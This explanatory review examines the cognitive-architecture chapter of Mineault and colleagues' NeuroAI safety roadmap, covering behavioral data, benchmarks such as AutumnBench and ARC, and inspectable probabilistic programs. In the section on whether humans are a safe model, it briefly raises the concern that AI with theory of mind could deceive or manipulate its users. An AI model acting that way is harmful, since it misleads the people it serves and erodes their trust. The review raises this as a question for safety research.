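# Patrick Mineault's roadmap on building safer AI with human-like cognitive architectures

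## What the roadmap proposes and why human-like thinking might be safer

NeuroAI is research that combines neuroscience with artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it has aimed to make machines more capable. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap of about a hundred pages, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) asked whether it could also make them safer. They note that humans, the only known agents with general intelligence, also cope with unfamiliar situations, explore the world without constant disaster, understand what a speaker means and cooperate. They attribute these abilities to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms. Engineers who understood those well enough might be able to build the same abilities into AI.

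Patrick Mineault, the lead author, is a neuroscientist with a doctorate from McGill University. He lists earlier jobs at Google, Meta and the Montreal AI institute Mila on Devcon's *Patrick Mineault* page. He now funds research at the Amaranth Foundation, a philanthropy for neuroscience and longevity, according to the Roots of Progress Institute's *Patrick Mineault* page.

The first version of the roadmap, from November 2024, has fourteen authors and evaluates seven proposals, which range from simulating brains neuron by neuron to fine-tuning AI on brain recordings. The April 2025 revision added an eighth proposal, training AI on a curriculum modeled on evolution, and another author, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. Both versions specify each proposal, evaluate its impact on safety and its feasibility, and recommend what to do next. Their evaluation of impact favors ideas that improve safety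 without drastically increasing what AI can do.

Section 5, "Develop better cognitive architectures", is essentially unchanged between the versions. Six of the co-authors contributed it: Eli Bingham, Julian Jara-Ettinger, Emily Mackevicius, Marcelo Mattar, Karen Schroeder and Zenna Tavares. Jara-Ettinger worked at Yale, Mattar at New York University, and the other four at the research institute Basis. Mineault put his name to the whole document, but the claims in this section are primarily those of its six contributors.

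### The ideas behind the proposal

The roadmap's authors borrow their account of technical safety from a framework that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced in 2018. It has three parts.

- **Specification** means asking for the right behavior, so that a system does what people mean and not merely what they say.
- **Robustness** means keeping that behavior in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Mineault illustrates its absence with his dog Marvin, in The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, an essay he wrote in his own name. An image classifier correctly labels Marvin a chihuahua. After someone adds a little targeted noise, too faint for a person to see, it confidently labels him a microwave.
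- **Assurance** means verifying that a system works as intended, for instance by looking inside it.

A cognitive architecture is a formal theory of how a mind represents knowledge, updates it, reasons and acts, and it can be run as a program. Psychologists and cognitive scientists built the existing ones to explain human thought. These programs consist of separate modules with clear interfaces, so a researcher can check each module without understanding everything at once. However, most took experts many years to build by hand and explain only a few psychological effects in narrow tasks.

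The six contributors want a much broader architecture that includes human inductive biases. An inductive bias is a built-in assumption that makes a learner favor some explanations over others when data is scarce. One of their examples is object permanence, the understanding that things continue to exist when nobody can see them. A driver who sees a child walk behind a parked van slows down, assuming the child is still there and may come out on the other side. A learning system without that assumption would have to learn it from examples, including some accidents.

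Approaches to getting such assumptions from the brain differ in how closely they copy it. Mineault and his coauthors sort them using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels of explanation. When someone walks home, the computational level is the problem they are solving, which is to get home quickly. The algorithmic level is the procedure they use, perhaps searching a mental map or following a memorized list of turns. The implementation level is the neurons that carry out the procedure. Simulating a brain in biophysical detail copies it at the implementation level, while they place cognitive architectures at the computational level, the most abstract of the three.

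The roadmap's organizing theory is resource rationality, the view that minds make the best use they can of limited time and computation. It connects the problem a mind is solving to the procedure it uses. A resource-rational walker, for example, stops planning a route when the minutes a better one would save are no longer worth the effort of finding it. More generally, the best strategy has the highest expected benefit after subtracting the burden of thinking. If people do reason this way, then knowing a person's goals, beliefs and limits on thinking makes it possible to predict their choices, including many of their mistakes. The contributors hope for the same predictability in AI. The roadmap describes the evidence as converging on resource rationality but also calls the agreement a "loose consensus", which seems the fairer description.

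### The safety argument, step by step

With these ideas in place, the chapter's argument runs as follows.

1. Developers improve AI by testing models on benchmarks and keeping those that score best. This has produced rapid gains in capability, but no theory that predicts what a system can do or how it will fail.
2. Safety needs a definition of "safe" in formal terms that a computer can execute. Without one, nobody can reliably engineer a system to be robust or aligned, or verify that it is.
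3. Human inductive biases would supply much of that definition. They favor reasonable readings of limited data, guide exploration in new situations and provide defaults under uncertainty.
4. Researchers have not managed to write these biases out by hand, except in small demonstrations. They should therefore collect human behavior across many tasks and let machine-learning systems acquire the biases by fitting it.
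5. The result would be modular and open to inspection. Researchers could follow the flow of information between modules, verify each one separately, and place safety constraints and monitoring where they meet.

Other researchers share the complaint in step 1. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) also traces safety concerns partly to AI's lack of interpretability. But it proposes a different solution, grounding AI in actions, compositional structure and episodic memory, so it is better evidence for the problem than for the roadmap's solution.

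Steps 2 and 3 do not fully fit together, because step 2 calls for a definition of "safe" and step 3 describes "human-like". Object permanence would let a self-driving car infer that a child is still behind a van, but it would not give the car a reason to avoid hitting the child. The roadmap adds that "basic social biases" help people learn appropriate behavior from few examples, but it does not specify these biases, even though they are the ones that matter most for safety.

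There is also a gap between steps 2 and 4. A pile of human data is not a formal definition of anything. A neural network fitted to the data might acquire the right assumptions and still leave researchers with no readable account of what they are. The contributors try to close this gap with three linked foundation models, large neural networks trained on broad data and then used for many tasks:

- A *behavioral foundation model* would predict what people or animals do across many tasks.
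- A *cognitive foundation model* would write a readable probabilistic program, one with random choices in it, that explains the behavior in a given task.
- An *inference foundation model* would quickly approximate the conclusions that such a program implies.

The argument's claims about inspection all depend on the cognitive foundation model. If the programs it writes are wrong, or if they reproduce the behavior but not the process behind it, researchers will be inspecting the wrong process.

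The contributors believe that such a system is "within reach of today's technology". They name three obstacles: the cost of collecting enough behavioral and neural data, the computing power for training, and the labor of building a suitable programming language. They consider these risks mostly independent, which may be true of the budget but is less true of the models. They suggest training the cognitive model partly on data from the behavioral model, and the inference model partly on data from the cognitive model, so an error in the behavioral model could pass to the other two.

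### Are humans a safe model?

The obvious objection to making AI think like humans is that humans are dangerous. They wage war, favor their own family and group, judge by shortcuts that others can exploit, and often fail to cooperate. None of the three obstacles concerns this objection.

Mineault and colleagues take up the objection early in the roadmap, in a box titled "Are Humans Safe?" They concede that a naive copy of the brain's architecture would reproduce its weaknesses along with its strengths, and that choosing an admirable person as the template (they mention Gandhi) raises hard questions about identity and values. They also acknowledge that even a faithful copy might behave differently after different experiences, as identical twins do.

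The roadmap proposes copying only selected human properties. Those it considers worth copying include robust perception, the capacity for cooperation, and theory of mind, the ability to infer what others believe, want and intend. According to the roadmap, this selection should be most straightforward at the computational and algorithmic levels. The argument therefore supports cognitive architectures better than whole-brain simulation, which would copy good and bad properties together.

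Mineault gives the same answer in The Transmitter, writing that there is no need to "import brains wholesale". He adds that many of the aspects of cognition most relevant to safety are poorly characterized, including how people simulate one another's minds to cooperate. This is a large admission, because researchers can't reliably pick out properties they can't yet describe.

The answer also assumes that a designer can separate the good properties from the bad ones. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has examined the related idea of reverse-engineering the innate drives behind human social behavior and installing an edited set in an AI. In *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12: two paths forward*, he judges that some drives are separable. He thinks one brain circuit lies behind schadenfreude and picking fights and another behind compassion for friends, so a designer could turn the first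 down, possibly to zero, and the second up. Although he is sympathetic to copying from humans, he expects side effects and warns that other social and antisocial drives may be "profoundly inextricable". This is one researcher's reading of unsettled neuroscience, and it concerns motives more than reasoning.

Theory of mind, which Mineault and colleagues single out for copying, is a hard case because a liar also needs it to work out what the other person already knows and expects to hear. For this reason, *The Role of Cognition in Dishonest Behavior*, a review of the psychology of lying and cheating, treats theory of mind as a precondition for any dishonesty. In *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021) tested 97 Chinese children three times, about four months apart, starting at an average age of just under four. Children's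 understanding that people want different things and their understanding of who has access to which knowledge both predicted how lying developed, but their understanding that people can hold different or false beliefs did not.

This gives the selective approach a little support, since theory of mind evidently has parts, and not all of them are associated with lying. Unfortunately, the parts associated with lying are the ones a helpful assistant would need most, because an AI cannot follow an ambiguous instruction well without some grasp of what the user wants and knows. One correlational study of preschoolers cannot settle the matter, but regardless of its results, the same skill serves both helping and deceiving. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) raises a corresponding concern that AI systems built to model emotion or social cognition might manipulate their users. Leaving out a module would not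 solve this. The AI would need goals that lead it to use the skill honestly, and inductive biases such as object permanence do not provide those goals.

The chapter's method makes selection even harder, because a model that learns by fitting human behavior will pick up whatever regularities the behavior contains. It could learn favoritism along with object permanence. Researchers could try to filter beforehand by choosing the tasks, or afterwards by editing the programs. The chapter calls for modules that researchers can modify and validate separately, but it offers no test for deciding which biases to keep and which to remove.

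Selecting only some human traits also rules out what Byrnes calls the easy and reliable kind of safety argument. If an AI fell within the normal human range in every respect, one could predict its conduct by looking at people. A selectively edited mind is outside that range by design. An AI outside the range in any respect requires a much harder argument, based on a detailed understanding of how drives and experience combine to produce moral behavior. Yet part of the roadmap's case for human-like AI is that people already have experience dealing with human-like intelligence. A defender could reply that this experience still applies to individual components, which is plausible for object permanence but less so for social assumptions, whose effects depend on the rest of the mind.

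### The proposal's place in the roadmap

The roadmap's summary table lists cognitive architectures under "simulation" and "assurance", while the chapter on them presents them as a unified approach to specification, robustness and assurance. The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because Mineault and colleagues define simulation as emulating human minds with all their safety-relevant properties, which they say bears on all three parts of safety. But the "simulation" label and the chapter's stated aim of "a comprehensive model of the mind as a whole" both fit poorly with the promise to copy selectively.

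The chapter is in tension with the rest of the roadmap in two other ways. The contributors want AI that is both safer and more capable than today's, while the roadmap's evaluation method favors safety gains that do not greatly raise capability. Mineault and his coauthors also warn that relying heavily on only the computational or algorithmic level may miss details that make brains robust.

The roadmap's closing recommendations do not include a cognitive architecture, a new probabilistic programming language or a foundation model of cognition, although the six contributors had sketched the sort of "concerted engineering effort" that might have been included. The roadmap gives no reason for the omission. It lists five kinds of project that merit a coordinated effort within seven years: better neural interfaces, large recordings of brain activity during natural behavior, virtual animals, reconstructed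 brain circuits, and foundation models of neural activity. For ordinary academic research, it suggests using neural data to improve robustness, developing interpretability tools, and creating benchmarks for human-aligned representations. The project to record people and animals during natural behavior comes closest to supporting the chapter's proposal, because it would produce some of the data the proposed models need. Mineault's essay in The Transmitter also calls for large-scale neuroscience and does not mention cognitive architectures.

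## Learning human assumptions from tasks and behavior

In the roadmap's cognitive-architecture chapter, its six contributors propose choosing a range of tasks and recording how people do them, instead of writing out human inductive biases by hand. They call the tasks and data an "implicit specification" of the biases, because a standard model "could learn the inductive biases simply by fitting the human data".

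A researcher could specify object permanence explicitly by writing a program rule that objects persist when out of sight, or implicitly by providing thousands of recordings of drivers slowing down after a child walks behind a van. During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next action by a driver, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that it assigns higher probabilities to what the drivers actually did. If assuming that the child still exists helps predict the drivers' actions, training should push the model toward something equivalent to that assumption.

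But the recordings may fit other assumptions equally well. Perhaps the drivers slow down near vans out of habit. A model trained only on these recordings could learn that habit and then fail to slow down for a child who disappears behind a hedge. To tell the two explanations apart, experimenters need situations where the explanations predict different behavior, such as a child behind a hedge or a van with nobody near it. The method therefore saves theorists some work but adds a good deal for the people who design the tasks.

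### Choosing the tasks

The contributors want tasks that people do much better than AI, that draw on widely applicable assumptions, and that people and machines can do through the same interface.

When people far outperform machines on a task, Mineault and his coauthors take it as a sign that people have a useful bias that machines lack. Their main example is ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. When they wrote the roadmap, language models had not matched people on ARC, even with enormous amounts of computation. They also mention Bongard problems, where the solver infers a visual concept from examples that fit it and examples that don't, and PHYRE, a set of physics puzzles.

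The contributors want broad tasks, whereas psychologists normally use narrow ones to help isolate one effect. The contributors prefer something like Physion, a test of predicting how physical scenes will unfold, because researchers can use it to generate endless varieties of scene. ARC's interface gives computers and people the same puzzle, stored as a grid of integers that a computer reads as numbers and a person sees as colors.

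Suitable tasks could come from psychology experiments, video games, or records of everyday activities such as chess games, forecasts and collaborative programming. The contributors would also use animal behavior, partly to avoid mistaking effects of human language or culture for general principles of intelligence.

The roadmap's contributors consider existing datasets insufficient. Most record either behavior or brain activity, usually in a single constrained task, and many psychology experiments repeat the same kind of trial under fixed conditions. Yet people's most impressive decisions often come in situations they have met only once. The contributors therefore want experiments that follow the same people across many tasks and deliberately vary the conditions. Virtual reality would help because researchers can record people's gaze, movement and pupil dilation (an index of attention and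 surprise) while they walk freely on a treadmill that moves in every direction.

### From the data to a model of behavior

The first model trained on these data would be the behavioral foundation model, which should also predict behavior on kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on. Researchers could start with a model of people in general and fine-tune it to one person's quirks. They could also run it alongside an ordinary AI system and see where the two respond differently to an unexpected input. Psychologists could try out a hypothesis on simulated participants before paying for real ones.

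The main attempt at such a model is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025. Marcelo Mattar, one of the chapter's six contributors, co-authored the paper. The team fine-tuned a large language model on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, containing more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training better than existing cognitive models did. It also predicted well when the team changed an experiment's cover story or structure, or moved to a new domain.

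That is good evidence that one model can predict behavior across many tasks, but weaker evidence that it does so by thinking as people do. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues found that Centaur could recall strings of up to 256 digits. People usually manage about seven, and a model with human memory limits should fail at similar lengths.

Mineault and colleagues give a general version of this criticism in their chapter on brain data. They warn that a system can imitate human behavior by a shortcut and then "fail catastrophically" in conditions unlike its training. The contributors reply that they never meant a behavioral model to be an explanation. They want it to supply data for the cognitive foundation model, whose programs are supposed to provide the explanation. This answers the complaint that Centaur is not a theory, but the cognitive foundation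 model could still inherit the shortcuts.

### AutumnBench, a test of learning by exploring

Two of the contributors, Karen Schroeder and Zenna Tavares, have since helped to build a set of tasks close to what the chapter describes. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, introduced AutumnBench, and an expanded version appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It consists of 43 small grid worlds, each with hidden rules. A player first explores a world with no goal or reward, pressing keys, clicking on cells, waiting, or resetting everything to the start. The player then takes one of three tests, which makes 129 tasks in all:

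- filling in a hidden part of the grid after watching a partly masked sequence,
- spotting the moment when the world's rules change,
- planning a series of actions that produces a given arrangement.

The team compared 517 people with five AI models from 2025. People scored 90.2%. The best model, OpenAI's o3, scored 27.5%, and the worst scored 15.7%.

The exact size of this gap means little, because people and models were scored and tested differently. For each problem, Warrier and colleagues took the 80th-percentile score from 20 human attempts, because many online participants seemed not to be trying, while each model got one attempt. The composite "human" is therefore good at every problem, which few real people are. People also watched a colored grid that advanced on its own several times a second, while the models read the grid as lists of color words and had unlimited time for each step.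 The extra time favors the models and the picture probably favors the people, so it is hard to say which way the comparison leans overall. Still, a lead of more than 60 points would probably remain after correcting for these differences.

People's behavior while exploring is more useful for the chapter's purpose than their scores. After a reset, people tended to repeat almost the same actions with a small variation, as a scientist does when changing one thing at a time. The similarity between actions before and after a reset, where 1 means identical, averaged 0.64 for people and between 0.19 and 0.36 for the models. People also triggered 92.5% of each world's hidden rules on average, compared with 69% to 83% for the models. In the tests themselves, the models often stuck to a rule they had learned even after noticing evidence against it.

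The team also built a program with complete access to each world's true rules, and it still did significantly worse than people on all three tests. People's advantage must therefore come partly from how they reason and plan with what they know, which makes that advantage harder to extract as a list of assumptions.

Average scores rose with computing cost in 25 of the 43 worlds and stayed flat or fell in the other 18. Warrier and colleagues take this as a sign of limits that more resources alone can't overcome. But they compared cheaper models with more expensive ones, which differ in many ways besides computing power, so the result doesn't establish how any one model would perform with a larger budget.

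A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 39.9% under the same conditions. It did better than o3 at planning (56%, up from 33%) and at filling in hidden regions (44%, up from 28%), but not at spotting a change in the rules (20%, down from 22%). This last ability may matter most for safety, since an AI that doesn't notice a change in its surroundings will keep applying rules that no longer hold. One model's results are limited evidence, but they suggest that an overall score can rise while a particular human advantage remains.

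### The human lead on ARC

The contributors wrote that a large human lead over AI is "currently" a good sign of a bias worth studying. They were wise to include "currently", because humans no longer lead on the contributors' main example.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the original puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 98.5% for the best models. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set, GPT-6.2 has reached 95.8%. The human score usually given for that set is 100%, which means that each puzzle was tried by between two and ten members of the public and solved by at least two of them. An individual could score well below 100%.

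ARC-AGI-3 is the benchmark most similar to AutumnBench because it replaces the static puzzles with unfamiliar games that the player must work out by acting. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, reviewers of 160 of their games found that the models correctly noticed the local effects of an action but misunderstood the game as a whole. Some settled on a wrong idea and never gave it up, much as the models in AutumnBench had. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported a new high of 30.2%, which was the record on July 24, 2026. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% less than three months later, and GPT-6.2 scored 100% in November.

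Claude Opus 4.6 trailed people by 50 points on AutumnBench, but today's best models may no longer be that far behind. Its successor, Opus 4.7, was among the models that scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3 before scores on that benchmark rose sharply.

The human lead also depends on the setup in which the model is tested. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% when the setup preserved its earlier reasoning. People need no special setup to bring their memories to a game. A researcher using the first setup would have concluded that people have a large advantage in learning new games, when much of the difference came from how the model's memory was organized. The choice of model matters as much. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3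 in November.

The chapter's first criterion, choosing tasks where people outperform machines, fails as a lasting way to select tasks. A project that spends two years recording people on such tasks may finish after machines have caught up. The recordings could still be valuable, because a perfect score is little evidence of how a model achieved it. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize found that it turned games into compact sets of logical rules, in a shorthand it invented. That resembles the program-like thinking the contributors attribute to people, but only detailed human data can show whether it rests on the same assumptions. Tasks where people and machines behave differently would suit this purpose better than tasks where machines score lower.

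### Consistency as a replacement

Another candidate is reliability, meaning whether a model gets a task right every time and also gets close variants right. Scores from single attempts don't measure this. For example, AutumnBench gave each model one attempt per problem, so its results can't show whether a model that succeeded once would succeed again.

This is clearly an attractive target for safety research, because a robust system has to cope with changed conditions, and a close variant of a familiar question is about the mildest such change. It also fits the contributors' wish to see how people handle controlled changes to a task.

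Inconsistency does not necessarily mean that a model lacks some special human bias. If a model answers correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get five answers in a row right about 86% of the time (0.97^5 ≈ 0.86). A small, ordinary error rate can therefore produce a fall of this size.

People aren't perfectly consistent either. They get bored, misread questions and change their minds, so a fair test would give them the same repeated and varied questions as the models. The gap in consistency is probably more useful to study than the gap in single-try accuracy, provided that researchers look at which variants cause the failures. A model that fails at random needs to make fewer errors, but if it fails whenever an irrelevant detail changes, it is relying on the wrong feature, and a human assumption might help.

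### Would closing the gap make AI more capable?

If people outperform AI at a task, teaching AI the assumptions behind their success makes it better at that task. The roadmap gives priority to safety work that doesn't greatly raise capability, yet the chapter's first criterion selects areas where AI lacks a capability.

AutumnBench gives this objection some empirical support. Warrier and colleagues found that six models' rankings on their benchmark closely matched their rankings on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, with a correlation of 0.89. They see this as encouraging evidence that learning how a world works carries over to practical tasks. It also suggests that progress on tasks like AutumnBench's may go along with progress in commercially valuable skills. Six models are too few to be conclusive, and general improvement between models could raise both scores without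 one causing the other.

A defender of the chapter could reply that AI companies are closing these gaps anyway, as ARC has shown, so a modest academic project would add little to the pace. They could also reply that the data need not go into training, since the contributors want to use models of human behavior to find where existing AI systems react to unexpected inputs differently from people. The second reply is stronger, but it defends a smaller project than the chapter proposes, because the contributors also want to build new systems with human-like biases from the start.

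### Can the research keep up?

Mineault and his co-authors concede that neuroscience has historically moved far too slowly to affect AI. By their figures, the number of neurons researchers can record doubles every 5.2 years with electrodes and every 1.6 years with imaging, while the computing power used for AI doubles every 6 to 10 months. Over three years at those rates, the number of neurons recorded would grow about 1.5-fold with electrodes and 3.7-fold with imaging, while AI compute would grow between 12-fold and 64-fold.

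In 2025 the Amaranth Foundation, where Mineault works, asked for ideas suited to a world in which artificial general intelligence arrives within about three years.

This problem affects behavioral data much less than brain recordings. Mineault and colleagues note that behavioral data are easy to collect at scale through crowdsourcing websites and can be less noisy than neural data. They cite estimates that speech carries about 39 bits of information per second and that many other kinds of behavior carry at most 10. Twelve of the fourteen results they list for devices that read information from the brain fall below 10 bits per second. Brain recordings would be worth paying for only if they offered something behavior can't, such as evidence of an intention a person conceals. The chapter's plan could therefore begin with behavior alone, although Mineault and colleagues would like neural data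 too.

Although behavior is cheaper to study than brains, Mineault (2026) groups both as expensive in *Building AI Neuroscience*, in contrast to mathematics and programming, where AI agents can test ideas quickly at little cost. He proposes using AI agents as scientists and moving as much of the work as possible onto computers through large reusable datasets and simulated brains, with experiments on real subjects to check the results. This would speed up analysis more than data collection, because people would still take just as long to learn an unfamiliar game.

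The pace that matters for the chapter's plan is how quickly tasks go out of date, not how quickly neuroscientists add electrodes. The best score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 30% to 97% in less time than many laboratories need to design an experiment, recruit participants and analyze their behavior.

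## Writing thought as programs that can be inspected

A behavioral model such as Centaur can predict what people will do without producing a readable explanation. The roadmap proposes writing the explanation as a probabilistic program, which researchers can run forward to simulate what might happen or backward from an observation to infer what probably caused it.

Cognitive scientists developed the most general languages for these programs as candidates for a "language of thought", a code in which minds might represent the world. Several, including Stan, PyMC and Pyro, are now widely used. Eli Bingham, one of the chapter's contributors, was first author of the paper on Pyro.

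### A robot on a wet floor

Suppose a robot is carrying a glass across a kitchen. Its program assigns a prior probability of 0.1 to the floor being wet. The camera then detects a shine, which has probability 0.8 on a wet floor and 0.2 on a dry one.

The probability that the floor is wet and shines is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the probability that it is dry and shines is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. The posterior probability that the floor is wet, given that it shines, is therefore 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31. The robot slows down because a rule tells it to do so whenever this probability is above 0.2.

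An inspector can read every number here, change one and run the program again. On polished tiles, for instance, a dry floor might shine half the time. Changing that probability from 0.2 to 0.5 lowers the posterior to about 0.15, and the robot no longer slows down. If the inspector finds this too risky, they can lower the rule's threshold to 0.1 and confirm that the robot now slows down. Testing could reveal the same problem in a neural network that turned camera images directly into walking speeds, but the inspector would have no line of code to correct.

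Now suppose someone has spilled cooking oil. The robot also has a moisture sensor, which reads "dry" with probability 0.9 on a dry floor and 0.1 on a wet one. Oil shines but contains no water, so the camera detects a shine and the sensor reads "dry". Given both readings, the probability of a wet floor is only about 0.05, so the robot crosses the oil at full speed.

Checking each module wouldn't reveal that the program has no variable for oil. The camera and the sensor worked, the arithmetic is right, and the program applied its rule correctly. An alarm for improbable observations wouldn't help either, because the program assigns a probability of about one in six to a shine together with a "dry" reading.

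The program is easy to fix once someone thinks of oil. Adding it as a third possibility with a prior of 0.05 raises the probability of a slippery floor to about 0.22, and the robot slows down. Checking modules one by one can show that each does its job, but not that together they cover everything that matters.

### What the contributors want to build

The wet-floor program is easy to write by hand. To cover a much wider range of behavior, the contributors propose a new programming language, tasks written in it as runnable programs, and two foundation models to do the work that experts now do.

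| Component | What goes in | What comes out | In the robot's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming language | Code that can include neural networks as parts | A runnable model of how an agent represents a situation and reasons about it | The floor program, with a vision network judging whether there is a shine |
| Task program | The agent's sensors and actions, and the state of the outside world | A runnable definition of the task | Crossing a simulated kitchen without spilling |
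| Cognitive foundation model | A task description, recorded behavior, or both | The source code of a probabilistic program | The floor program, written from recordings of people carrying drinks |
| Inference foundation model | A program's priors, new data, and a limit on computation | An approximate posterior | A figure close to 0.31, in time for the next step |

Separating the task from the agent's model of it helps with testing. A tester can put oil in the simulated kitchen even though the robot's own program has no variable for it, and watch the robot fail, but the tester has to think of adding oil first. Writing the task as code also lets the tester change one feature and keep the rest, whereas Mineault and colleagues observe that researchers today tend to treat two tasks as either identical or unrelated.

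The neural parts bring back some of the opacity that the programs were meant to remove. An inspector can read the line that calls a vision network to check whether the floor shines, but can't read the network itself. Faint noise, like the kind that got Mineault's chihuahua classified as a microwave, could keep the network from detecting the shine. The surrounding program limits some of the damage, since a false detection can't by itself raise the probability of a wet floor above 0.31. But missing a real shine, which is the more dangerous mistake, can lower that probability to 0.03.

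The contributors also want the language to support neural networks that write new programs while another program is running. This would make the system far more flexible, but it might then run code that differs from what an inspector approved.

### Small programs and what they leave out

The floor program has only two possible explanations, but a program with 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion combinations, and each further variable doubles the number. Algorithms can often avoid checking them all, but no known method does so efficiently in every case. The contributors acknowledge that exact Bayesian inference is "intractable in general", so they want an inference foundation model to approximate it.

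A simple way to approximate the answer is to run the program forward many times and keep only the runs that match the observation. In 1,000 runs of the original floor program, about 260 would produce a shine, and the floor would be wet in about 80 of those, which gives 0.31 again. This method works badly for rare observations because it discards nearly all the runs.

Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and Iris van Rooij argued in 2011 that approximation doesn't solve the problem, citing mathematical proofs that approximating these inferences can be intractable too. They were criticizing Bayesian models of the mind in general, but their argument applies to any inference model meant to handle arbitrary programs. Approximation may still work well on a restricted class of programs, but anyone who defends it on those grounds has to specify that class.

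If a fast approximation returned 0.15 instead of 0.31, the robot would fail to slow down even though its program was correct. Inspectors would therefore have to check the inference model as well as the program. They could compare its answers with exact ones for small programs, but not for large ones, where they most need the comparison.

The best reply to the intractability objection comes from Joshua Tenenbaum, a cognitive scientist at MIT. His essay in the journal *Daedalus*, *Language Is Not All You Need* (2026), makes the strongest current case for thinking in programs. He proposes that minds build a small program for the situation at hand, containing only the variables that seem relevant, and then discard it, rather than holding one giant program for the whole world. Inference in a small program is fast. He argues that language models should help retrieve background knowledge and turn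 it into code, and that probabilistic inference should do the reasoning.

This reply makes inference manageable by leaving things out, which is how the robot failed. The hard part becomes choosing what goes into the program, rather than calculating with it.

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, tested whether a machine can make that choice as people do. Tenenbaum co-wrote the paper, so it is not independent support for his essay. Participants read short descriptions of tug-of-war, canoe races or biathlons and answered eight questions about each, such as how strong an athlete was, how hard they had tried and who would win next. They gave five answers per question to show how uncertain they were.

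The machine used the language model Llama-3.1-70B to translate the description into code, add background knowledge, list which variables depend on which, and write a complete program. It then ran the program to get its answers. The three experiments required progressively more of this background knowledge:

- In the first, 78 people read a description that spelled out how strength and effort affect results.
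- In the second, 80 people read one that named the variables but did not explain how they interact.
- In the third, 20 people also read a new fact that an earlier participant had made up, such as an athlete pulling a shoulder muscle or taking an energy drink.

The programs' answers generally matched people's about as well as one random half of the participants matched the other half. Overall, they matched people's answers better than Llama did when it answered without writing a program, even when it reasoned step by step. The advantage was largest in the third experiment, although there was little difference on the biathlon. Without a program, Llama tended to change its ratings too much after upsets, sometimes reversing its ratings of two athletes after one surprising result.

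The third experiment is the most relevant to the oil problem, because programs written by hand in advance have no variable for an energy drink. The system added that variable and multiplied the athlete's pulling strength by 1.3. But someone had told it about the drink, and even in the second experiment it was told the main variables. Nobody tells the robot about the oil, and Wong and colleagues did not test whether their system could identify an important hazard that no one had mentioned.

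The number 1.3 is also a guess by the language model. An inspector can see and change it, which is an advantage, but can't tell whether it is right just by looking at it. The system accepted the first program that ran and returned an answer. Some of the programs contained mistakes, such as leaving out an average that the system's own written description called for.

The comparison is also dated, since Llama-3.1-70B is a 2024 model. Wong and colleagues expected the leading reasoning models both to answer such questions better and to write better programs. Tenenbaum calls the work preliminary and adds that people wrote at least part of the code in each area where such models predict human reasoning very accurately.

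### Recovering programs from behavior

If a robot acts by running the floor program, an inspector can read the program to see what causes the robot's actions. But a program that a cognitive foundation model infers from recordings of people is only a hypothesis about how they think.

Several groups now search for such programs automatically. According to *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025), Castro and colleagues (2025) had a language model write programs, which researchers then ran and fit to human or animal data. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) reports a similar search for readable Python programs that explain how people and language models play repeated rock-paper-scissors. It presents the programs as candidate explanations and does not claim that they are the true mechanism.

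The largest recent test uses people's mistakes on ARC, the grid puzzles the contributors chose as their main example. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, analyzed 7,402 wrong answers from 1,387 people. They started from a correct program for each puzzle, had a language model propose changes to as many as eight lines, and kept the altered programs that produced the person's wrong answer when run. These programs contain no random choices, so they are simpler than the ones the chapter proposes.

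The method found a matching program for 49% of the wrong answers. In one puzzle, the solver should color the least common shape red and the others blue. The program that matches the most common error colors the rightmost shape red instead, a rule that fits the first two examples but not the third. The team sorted the modeled errors by type for about half of the puzzles. In about 45% of those errors, as in this one, the operation was right but relied on the wrong feature.

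A wrong answer often had more than one explanation, with a median of two programs per answer. For example, if a solver should recolor a whole square but leaves its center unchanged, the same picture can come from a program that recolors only the background cells or from one that skips the step that fills the middle. LeGris and colleagues also tested the method on 148 errors they had produced with known programs. When they allowed three changes, it found a matching program for all but one error, but it recovered the exact original program only about two-thirds of the time.

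This is the same problem as with the drivers near the van, and one remedy is again to find a new puzzle on which the two programs give different answers. Another is to reject implausible programs during the search. In *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026) added one check that removes structurally invalid models and another that removes redundant parameters. On three behavioral tasks, their models performed about as well as specialized ones. These checks narrow the choice, but a program with a plausible structure can still be the wrong one.

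LeGris and colleagues also applied their method to AI, which may be its most practical use for safety. It reproduced between 51% and 63% of the errors made by two open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, with the latter tested at three settings. When GPT-OSS-120B had less computation for reasoning, its errors corresponded to simpler programs, which is consistent with the theory of resource rationality. Researchers can use the method to get readable hypotheses about an existing system without rebuilding it. But it leaves more than a third of the models' errors unexplained, so it cannot provide much assurance by itself.

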